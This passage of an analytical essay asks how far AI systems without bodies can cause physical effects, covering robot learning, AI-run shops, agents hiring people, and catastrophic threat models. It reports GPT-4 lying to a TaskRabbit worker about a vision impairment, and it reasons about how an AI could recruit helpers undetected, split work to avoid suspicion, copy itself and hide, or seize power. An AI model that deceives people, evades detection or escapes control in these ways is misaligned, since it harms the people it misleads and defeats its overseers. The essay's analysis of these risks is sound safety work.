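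Software can take over the job of watching a robot's attempts. Du and colleagues trained an open model to identify why a robot's movement had failed, and its accuracy, measured against human judgements, rose from about 33% to 74%. But software can't do much to shorten a real attempt. If a robot needs three minutes to load a plate, it can make at most 480 attempts a day, and someone or something has to take the plate out after each one. More robots would help, but that means buying hardware.

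### Practising in simulation

Simulation could solve both problems, because a simulated robot can practise thousands of times at once and the computer always has the plate's position. Lee reports that Figure gathered years' worth of simulated walking practice in a few hours. The trained model could then make a real robot walk without further changes.

The same method works much less well for hammering. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays still while a robot walks on it, but a hammer twists and slips in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can teach the robot a grip that fails in reality. Roboticists call this difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. Lee thinks most valuable physical work is more like hammering than walking, and gives a rope and a half-full glass of wine as examples of things nobody can simulate accurately enough to train a robot.

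Building better simulations is an online task, though, and coding agents have begun to do it. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 build 25 simulations of physical work, including welding, laundry folding and pouring wine. One agent wrote each simulation and collected evidence that it was realistic. Four others checked the simulation over three rounds, and one of them tried to break it. The checks mattered because an agent working alone might use an animation in place of missing physics, or adjust the numbers until the result merely looked right.

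In the wine simulation, the bottle glugs as air enters it, and it empties at the rate researchers had measured for a real one. This directly challenges Lee's example. But Aggarwal and Welleck tested their robots only in simulation, so they haven't shown that a robot trained this way could pour real wine. The agents were also much better at building the simulations than at working in them. Every leading model failed all 25 of the main test tasks, and the best one scored 32% on an easier set.

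There is some evidence that the sim-to-real gap can be crossed. The small model that Song Han's group trained entirely in simulation could control an unfamiliar real robot, though it often failed. Better software will probably narrow the gap a great deal, but the people or agents building simulations will still need measurements of how real materials behave.

### Slow reactions

The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and, according to Williams, could send only one to three commands a second. GPT-6 Astra can pause for several seconds between movements. A falling glass drops about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 1.2 metres in half a second, so a model that needs half a second to respond will usually be too late to catch it.

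Better software can probably remove most of this delay, especially with faster chips. A common solution is to pair a large model that plans with a small, fast one that controls the movements. Another is to have the large model write a program in advance, which the robot can run without waiting. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) combines the two ideas. Coding agents write and improve a collection of programs for a robot, and a general-purpose model picks one, waits for it to finish and then decides what to do next. The program can react quickly, but only to situations that its author anticipated. If a cat jumps onto the table, the robot may have to wait for the slower model again.

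### Hands, touch and wear

A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Newman reports that some robot hands have as many movable joints, and that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip. But no robot hand combines human levels of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors can't yet survive heavy use.

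Brooks describes an experiment that shows how much touch matters. In a video from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, she tries again with numb fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need a much better sense of touch than anyone has built.

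The experiment also partly supports the other side, because the woman did light the match. She could see what she was doing, could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and changed her approach when something went wrong. A clever enough controller might make up for poor touch in the same way, though it would be slower.

Brooks also argues that speech and image recognition became good by learning from huge collections of recordings, after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture sounds and pictures so that people elsewhere could understand them. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record and replay touch. If he is right, a company that collects millions of videos of hands is missing some of the most important information. A few researchers are trying to record touch. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person's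 finger movements control the robot's fingers while the system records what they touch.

Brooks was probably too pessimistic about how much robots could do without touch. He used Holson's household challenges to show how far robots were from human dexterity, but robots soon completed most of them, if unreliably. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. That interest doesn't make him wrong about hands, which he has worked on for decades.

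Moravec (1999) took nearly the opposite view in *Robots Among Us*. He thought engineers could already build bodies good enough for manual work, and that the missing part was the mind. If a person controlling a robot succeeds at a task on which its software fails, the body can't be the main problem. A remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has loaded dishes into a dishwasher using NEO, a humanoid robot made by the company 1X, so at least one existing robot body can do that job slowly. Moravec seems to have been closer to the truth about this task, though Brooks may well be closer about lighting a match or finding a screw behind a panel by feel.

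Wear is harder to solve with software. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have two parallel jaws or suction cups. A good controller can grip more gently and detect when a joint is loosening, but it can't replace the joint without hands of some kind. An AI system could help design a tougher finger, although someone would still have to make it and test it for thousands of hours.

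### From planning to direct control

In 2022, language models could plan for a robot but not move it. Ahn and colleagues at Google built a system called SayCan, which had a list of 551 skills such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Separately trained software carried out the skills, and the language model only helped to choose among them. SayCan gave each skill a score by multiplying two probabilities:

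$$\text{score} = P(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{situation})$$

The first probability came from the language model, and the second from software that had learned from experience how often a skill worked in a given situation. Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. But picking up the sponge might have a 0.05 chance of success, compared with 0.8 for looking for one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.03 and 0.24, so the robot starts by looking.

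Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks, many of them in a real kitchen. Taking the robot's situation into account nearly doubled its performance, and using a better language model improved it further. This was early evidence that better language models could help robots, but only with planning, since the better model did not improve the robot's grip.

RT-2 removed the separate movement software in 2023. Given an instruction and a camera image, the model output a short list of numbers that specified where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. The robot moved a few centimetres, took a new picture and ran the model again, often dozens of times for one task. In one test, researchers told it to move a can of Coca-Cola to Taylor Swift, and it moved the can to a photo of her, although she had never appeared in its robot training data. The paper *RT-2* (2023)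 calls this a transfer of web knowledge to robot control. The model had learned her face from the web, but it still needed the demonstrations from Google's kitchens to learn how to move.

General-purpose models can now control robots without special training, either by writing control programs or by specifying gripper positions themselves. At first, the programs depended heavily on human help. In March, *CaP-X* (2026) tested how well 12 models could write them. The models did worse when they had fewer ready-made building blocks written by human programmers, so some of the models' apparent skill belonged to those programmers.

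Newer models depend on such help much less. With the *VIA* system, Codex succeeded in 38% of attempts running on GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% on GPT-6 Astra. The developers used the agents unmodified, so the improvement came from the models. *VIA* was tested on only 11 tasks, though, and Astra often fails on harder ones.

Roboticists disagree about how far this can go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could eventually be very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, partly because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes.

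### Project Fetch

Anthropic's Project Fetch shows where digital skill can speed up a robotics job. In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight Anthropic staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own ideas.

The teams first steered the dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the dog find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

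The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team believed incorrect information it found online, gave up on the easiest method too early and eventually needed a hint from the organizers.

Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it wrote a steering program more quickly, although the other team's program was easier to use. The team with Claude also told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organizer had to grab the dog. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. There were only two teams and one day of work, so the difference in speed could be partly due to who was on each team.

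At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of it. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to move to the next task. The table shows the results, with the model's times averaged over three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
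|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five programming tasks timed | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Nearly everything Opus 4.7 did so quickly was an online task, such as working out how to connect to a sensor or writing a program to recognize a ball. The five tasks did not require it to develop the low-level control that moves the dog's legs. The result is strong evidence that a model can quickly learn to use an unfamiliar machine, but weak evidence about dexterity.

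Opus 4.7 failed when it had to return the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control where the ball went. People with hand-held controls could return the ball after some practice because they used closed-loop control, correcting their next push when they saw the ball drifting off course.

However, the people who tried to program this step also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. So Opus 4.7 did worse than an experienced programmer or a person with a controller, but no worse than the novices.

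Newer models are better at correcting their mistakes. Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra eventually recovered from 58% of its failed movements, and that half of its successful attempts included at least one failure. Still, it succeeded in 75% of attempts with no failed movements and only 40% of those with one or two. Many of these mistakes were also easier to correct than a badly aimed push of a beach ball, because a block the gripper misses usually stays where it is while the model computes its next movement, whereas the ball keeps rolling.

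### Does skill at programming carry over to robots?

If digital skill carries over to physical tasks, the models that are best at programming should also tend to be the best at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models on 13 coding benchmarks and on its own robot ratings, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

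This is a strong relationship, but it doesn't prove that learning to program makes a model better with robots. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so coding scores could partly reflect general progress. The relationship does fit with the fact that many of these models control robots by writing code.

The newest leading models are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points above that trend, which on Playground's scale means odds of about 9 to 1 that it outscores a model exactly on the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the trend, which means odds of about 3 to 1. General intelligence doesn't seem to explain this, because both models remain far above the trend after an adjustment for their scores on a broad intelligence index.

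Playground guesses that AI companies have started training their models specifically to control robots. A comparison with Google's models makes this more plausible. Gemini 4 Carbon has almost the same average coding percentile as GPT-6.2 Astra (84 and 86), but its robot rating is close to the trend. If progress in coding were enough to improve robot control, both models should have improved by similar amounts.

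Anthropic explained its own progress differently. In June, Ilie and colleagues wrote that Claude had improved with the robot dog through general scaling (larger models and more training), without any concerted effort to improve robotics skills. Anthropic knows how it trained its models, while Playground can only infer this from test scores. But both explanations could easily be true, because they concern different models. Anthropic was writing about Opus 4.7, and the models that broke Playground's trend came out in November.

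A possibility between the two is that a company could improve its models' robot skills without ever training them on a robot. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as unusually good at 3D modelling and operating computers, and either skill could help a model judge where a gripper should go. Playground accepts that public results can't yet identify the cause.

If general scaling is enough to improve robot skill, that skill should keep rising along with coding skill, and coding scores would give some warning of what robots will soon be able to do. If the recent jump in robot skill came from special training, a company could raise that skill suddenly, with little change in its model's other scores.

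### The teleoperation argument

Some people expect the gap to close once software is good enough at online tasks. A person can control a robot remotely with a computer and a network connection, so this looks like an online task. If so, a system that is better than people at *every* online task must also be better at controlling robots remotely.

The logic is sound, but it applies only to a system that is superhuman at every online task, which would be more capable than today's and may exist later. The systems of late 2026 outperform the best people at many online tasks, but that doesn't mean they can operate a robot well. If teleoperation counts as an online task, a model that can't put laundry into a washing machine by remote control is not yet superhuman at every online task.

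Counting teleoperation as a physical task is another way to reject the conclusion, but it doesn't change what the system can do. A system that had mastered fast video games, 3D design and unfamiliar software would already have many of the skills a robot operator needs, and would probably learn to operate robots well. This prediction assumes that those skills carry over, though, and the uneven results on paid online work are a reason for caution.

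Delay is a more practical objection. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message to a robot 10,000 kilometres away and back takes at least a tenth of a second. A human operator at the same distance has the same network delay, but people have an advantage when a model is slow to think. If a model takes three seconds to choose a movement, a human operator who reacts in a quarter of a second will do much better at tasks with moving objects. Software can avoid the network delay by running near the robot or inside it, while a human operator would have to travel there.

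An AI system can be better than people at operating a robot remotely and still be much worse than people doing the same task by hand. Remote operators are often slow and clumsy because they see through cameras and have little sense of touch. Suppose a person can load 60 dishes an hour by hand but only 10 through a robot. A system that loads 15 an hour with the same robot is faster than the remote operator, but it works at a quarter of the speed of a person loading by hand.

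This objection doesn't apply to every machine. People race drones only by remote control, so a system that beats champion pilots has beaten the best people at the task. The same is true of underwater robots working deeper than any diver can go. Software can also use information that a remote operator never receives, as the racing drone Swift did with its motion sensors.

A robot arm in a kitchen may benefit in the same way, because software can read the force on every joint and move each finger independently, while a human operator often has little more than an open-and-close control. Software might therefore eventually get much more out of today's robots than human operators can. It is hard to know how much more, because a human operator's performance gives only a lower limit on what the robot's body can do.

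## How can software without a body cause physical effects?

Software without a body can affect the physical world by getting people or machines to act. It can pay, persuade or deceive people, buy physical services online, or send commands to machines on a network. Each route has different requirements and can fail at different points.

| Route | What the software must supply | What the intermediary supplies | Where the chain can fail |
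|---|---|---|---|
| People | A way to reach them, a reason to help, clear instructions | Hands, senses, common sense, access to places | The person refuses, makes a mistake, fakes the result or tells someone |
| Businesses | Money, an order, an acceptable identity | Trained staff, tools, premises | The business checks the customer, questions the order or follows a bad order exactly |
| Connected machines | Access and valid commands | Force, precision and sometimes control software of its own | The machine is offline, a safety device blocks the command, or staff notice and take over |

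Whichever route the software uses, it also has to find out what happened. It can't go and look, so it may have to rely on a photo, a sensor reading or someone's report.

### People who are paid, persuaded or deceived

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether the model could get help from a stranger. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. It asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker half-jokingly asked if the model was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

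The model wrote the messages and invented the excuse, but a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser on the model's instructions. Current models can operate the browser themselves. Solving a CAPTCHA is an online task, so the test had no physical effect, but it is evidence that even a 2023 model could deceive a worker who was already a little suspicious.

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say they think being digital isn't much of a limitation, because an AI can get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. The comparison shows that a leader doesn't have to be present, but an imprisoned boss starts with loyal subordinates, a reputation and the threat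 of violence. An AI would usually have to build these from nothing, although unlike a prisoner it could approach thousands of people at once.

One example from Yudkowsky and Soares is GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. When OpenAI withdrew it in 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers. The model had not asked anyone to campaign for it, and Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably suggest that a system trying to win supporters could do much better. But demanding a pleasant chatbot's return is easier than taking risks on its behalf.

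Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and a website's listing for a Halloween parade that did not exist drew hundreds of people. Humans ran the website, and it is unclear how much of the mistake came from a language model. Both events show that words alone can bring a crowd to a particular place. But the people who came risked little more than a wasted evening, so the events are weak evidence about whether strangers would do something risky, secret or illegal. The persuasion trials used short written conversations, so they don't settle that either.

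### Marketplaces where AI agents hire people

Software can cause physical effects more directly by paying people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs such as inspecting a shop, collecting a package or documenting an event. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but anyone can create one, so the number of jobs on offer is a better guide to how much hiring happens.

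Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on one day in February. Ninety-nine were posted through channels meant for software, although a person could have been behind any of them. Workers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places offered across all the listings, or about 2.4%. The median listing had 29 applications, so a shortage of willing workers can't explain the low rate.

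YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a larger sample from the end of May. Of 779 listings that offered a task, 48.5% required physical action. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and these came from 20 account names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779, and rival marketplaces were almost empty. The listings suggest that AI agents still rarely hired people for physical work in mid-2026, although Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has a profile of RentAHuman that mentions live projects such as an AI-managed laundromat.

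The market is small but easy to misuse. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for fraud, impersonation and scouting places, and the median job on the site paid $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings with only one false alarm, but the site had no such screening. It also labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every poster that used a software channel, so workers couldn't reliably tell whether a person or software was hiring them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the law isn't ready for this kind of hiring.

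An employer that can't visit also has trouble checking the work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for photos and 27% for video. A worker can fake a photo, or do a job badly in a way the camera doesn't show.

A plan that needs many people is more likely to be discovered, even if each of them is unlikely to report it. Suppose the plan has $n$ separate roles. Each person the software approaches does the job with probability $s$, reports it with probability $r$, and otherwise drops out, in which case the software tries someone else. The chance of filling every role before anyone reports the plan is

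$$\left(\frac{s}{s+r}\right)^{n}.$$

If $s=0.6$ and $r=0.02$, the chance is about 97% for one role, 72% for ten and 37% for thirty. Dropouts delay the plan but don't stop it, because the software can replace them. This assumes that people decide independently and that one report ends the plan. The second assumption may be too optimistic if nobody takes the report seriously. The value of $r$ depends on what people know. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only a description of their own task, and a person who photographs a building for $25 may have nothing suspicious to report.

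### Buying from businesses

A business is often a better intermediary than a stranger because it has its own trained staff and equipment. A customer who wants a mural has to describe and pay for it, but doesn't need to know how to paint. The best evidence about software acting through businesses comes from shops in which a language model makes the decisions.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office as a shop for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. A second phase, which Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and added machines in New York and London. In 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, each managed by an AI agent. Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and Mona runs a café in Stockholm.

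| | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Chose stock, set prices, looked for suppliers, answered customers | Built the shop, restocked it, played the part of the wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Compared suppliers, set prices, created payment links, designed merchandise | Approved purchases, delivered goods, stacked shelves, rescued the AI from bad deals |
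| Andon Market | Chose stock, prices and opening hours, hired staff, commissioned a mural | Signed the lease, provided $100,000, greeted customers, restocked shelves |
| Stockholm café | Arranged electricity, internet, permits and wholesalers, hired staff | Provided about $21,000, made the coffee, served customers |

The café's AI did the office work and left the physical work to people who could already do it. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent, Mona, advertised the job, read the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers by itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that Mona obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a similar division of work at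 Andon Market.

An AI manager can give foolish instructions if it misunderstands the place it is managing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on how Mona, the AI manager, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

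The baristas' common sense made up for some of Mona's mistakes, so a system doesn't have to give perfect instructions to get a job done. But people who have to correct an order also learn what it is for, which would be a serious problem for a system trying to hide its plans.

Luna, an AI store manager, had more trouble managing people for months than hiring them. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

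The shops also depended on other people's money. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Loss-making weeks were rare by the end of the second phase, but Stan reports that Andon Market had not made a profit by August 2026.

The café is doing worse. By May, it had taken in about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). By November, it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). A business like that can't keep paying its baristas without outside money. But cafés are hard for people to run too, and a system as good at programming and hacking as the leading models might get money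 more easily in other ways.

Andon Labs also gave the AI a legal identity. The company signed the lease for the San Francisco shop, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and it formally employs the workers there on guaranteed pay. A system acting in secret would have to find a person or company to do the same, and each landlord, bank or employee would add to the risk of discovery. The shops are therefore good evidence that AI can direct physical work with its backers' support, but they provide little evidence that it could do so covertly.

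### Machines already on a network

Software can cause physical effects by sending commands to machines that will accept them. It needs access to those machines, which the owner may have granted or the software may have gained by breaking in. Human attackers have caused serious disruption this way. In December 2015, hackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. In October 2026, Nextgov reported that American officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases.

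Keeping a machine off the internet gives some protection, but people can still carry software onto it. Stuxnet, a program that damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran before security researchers discovered it in 2010, probably got into the plant on a removable drive. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment. People created Stuxnet, but the leading models can now do some of the same work, since GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

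A circuit breaker or a centrifuge takes simple commands, so an attacker needs no physical skill to operate it. The same is true of machines that already have good control software, such as a delivery robot that can find its way through a city and needs only an address.

An AI that takes over a robot arm or humanoid without such software also has to control its movements. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently smart AI could take over robots by hacking or by manipulating people, and that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. Their argument may apply to a future system with much better motor control. But taking over a robot doesn't give an AI that skill, and if GPT-6.2 Astra took over a humanoid today, it would probably still fail to load a washing machine.

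### How much skill survives the handover?

Yudkowsky and Soares also think it plausible that a superintelligent AI would need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". How well this would work depends partly on how much of the AI's knowledge the assistants could put into practice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

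Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Even if they had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

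The models look more useful when partial progress counts, because people who had them generally got further through the tasks. Using results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They call this a modest benefit. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger one, predicting that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks.

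Models of the same generation did far better on written questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models.

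Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, even within the experts' own specialties. The laboratory and question studies measured different things, so improvements of 4.2 times and 1.4 times aren't strictly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the laboratory result from the written tests alone.

Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost before anyone entered a laboratory. A novice may ask the wrong question, ignore a right answer or accept a wrong one, while an expert can notice when an answer makes no sense and ask a better question.

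Laboratory work caused further problems because some of the skill it requires, such as handling and judging by eye, is hard to explain in words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because videos can show the movements. The models also made mistakes, especially when recommending specific materials.

A text conversation is also a poor substitute for closed-loop control. A teacher standing beside a student can see and stop an error as it happens. A language model has only the information that the user notices and reports, and 40% of the people who had access to models never uploaded a picture. The heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at the one task where Hong and colleagues checked.

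Both studies used models from around mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the laboratory trial. Models have become much better since then, at least at mathematics and programming. Current ones probably make fewer mistakes in laboratory advice too, and one that watched through a camera could correct a novice much sooner. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

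However, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process. Better advice would also help with these problems, but it wouldn't give a beginner steady hands or months of practice.

### When the intermediary has to be skilled

Software needs no physical skill of its own if the person or machine it acts through can already do the job. It can have a parcel delivered, a wall painted or a crowd gathered by making a clear request and, in most cases, paying. It can open a circuit breaker if it has access to the controls. The capable AI systems of late 2026 could cause many such effects, and their weak performance with robot arms would hardly affect whether they succeeded.

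Even when an AI system's instructions are exactly right, a beginner may be unable to carry them out if the job is difficult. Unfamiliar laboratory work is the best-documented example, and repairing a complicated machine is probably another.

Hiring a specialist solves this problem but increases the risk of discovery, because specialists tend to understand what they are working on. In the second phase of Project Vend, the AI shopkeeper and its AI manager were ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A trained biologist might similarly recognize a dangerous request that a courier would not. An AI system could divide the work so that no specialist saw enough to become suspicious, but whoever put the parts together might need as much skill as any of the specialists.

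## Which catastrophic threats need physical ability, and at which step?

Nearly every catastrophe that people fear from AI includes a physical step, but the AI system would rarely need its own robots to carry it out. A cyberattack would use existing machines, and a political takeover would rely on people. A biological attack requires skilled laboratory work, which today would need a person. Human extinction would be hardest for a digital-only system, because it would have to kill the people it relies on for physical work.

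The table divides seven threat models into digital and physical steps. The last column is a judgement about whether the AI system itself would have to be good at controlling robots.

| Threat | Digital steps | Physical steps | Who or what could do the physical steps | Does the AI need robot skills? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on computer systems | Find a flaw, break in, send commands | Stopping or damaging equipment | The target's own machines | No |
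| Mass manipulation | Choose an audience, write and spread messages | Whatever the audience then does | The people it persuades | No |
| Models copying themselves | Copy the model's files, get computing power, hide | Powering and repairing servers | Data-centre staff, who needn't know | No |
| Automated AI research | Design experiments, write code, train better models | Making chips, building data centres | AI companies and their suppliers | No, though a lack of hardware could slow it |
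| Seizure of political power | Raise money, recruit, plan, deceive | Holding offices, policing, using force | Supporters, officials, soldiers | No, while people obey |
| Biological attack | Research and planning | Getting materials, laboratory work, release | Skilled people, or much better robots | No, with skilled help |
| Human extinction | Planning, deception, control of other systems | Reaching every group of survivors | People and existing machines at first, only machines at the end | Probably, at the end |

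A plan fails if any essential step fails. An AI system's poor physical ability therefore protects people only at essential steps that no person or existing machine would do for it.

### Attacks on computer systems

To attack a computer system, an AI has to find a flaw, break in, and then steal data, destroy it or send commands to equipment. These are all online tasks, and leading models already rank with the best specialists at some of them. If the attack has a physical effect, the target's own machinery produces it.

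Physical ability matters more after the attack. In Ukraine in 2015, staff restored power by hand, and a digital-only attacker couldn't have blocked the road to a substation to stop them. To cause a catastrophe, such an attacker would have to do damage that takes months to repair, or keep attacking faster than people can recover.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take this threat seriously, though they are generally sceptical of predictions that AI will escape human control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that hospitals, schools and power grids have weak defences, and accept that an attacker can use a new AI ability immediately, while an ordinary company may take years to reorganize its work around it. But they point out that automated tools have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders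 adopted the same tools, and could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems.

RAND, an American research organization, has tested how officials might respond to a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior US security officials. They first had to advise the president about a huge cyberattack. About a week later in the story, they learned that AI agents with unknown motives had caused it and were spreading through the world's networks. The agents could control robots, drones, and water and power systems.

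Many players thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond, and that agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to remove. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. The exercise is some evidence that a digital attacker could cause serious confusion, because players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. It is no evidence that AI could carry out such an attack, since the designers wrote the attack into the story.

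### Manipulation and self-copying

Mass manipulation is almost entirely digital. An AI can pick an audience, write to each person, and change its approach when a message fails. The harm comes from what people then do, such as rioting or supporting a war. The persuasion trials so far don't show that AI could cause anything on that scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In September 2025, they wrote that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected, had not happened. Even if their prediction holds, a lot of harm is still possible, because a worker who accepts good money for an errand without knowing its purpose isn't acting against their own interests in any way they can see.

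A model that copies itself to other computers would need access to its own files, computing power to run them, and a way to avoid attention. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky notes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that customers can generally rent server time without turning up in person. Technicians would still do the physical work, such as replacing broken parts, and they needn't know which programs use the hardware.

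Copying multiplies the abilities a model already has. A thousand copies can search a thousand programs for flaws, but none of them can load a dishwasher if the original model can't. Though not a catastrophe in itself, self-copying makes the other threats worse because people can no longer stop the model by switching off one set of computers.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is an indirect threat. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, their abilities might grow faster than people could test the systems or make them safe. Later systems could also become much better at controlling robots, so the clumsiness of today's systems would be a poor guide to what later ones could do.

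Designing experiments, writing code and training models are digital steps, and AI systems already do part of this work. But training uses chips, and chips come from factories. A simple formula shows how much the physical part could slow things down. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the time needed for an advance goes on physical work, such as building a data centre, and that AI makes everything else $k$ times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

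$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/k}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $k=100$, progress is about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast software research could not make it more than ten times faster. With $p=0.01$ and the same $k$, progress is about 50 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on $p$, which could be small if researchers can find better methods using the chips they already have.

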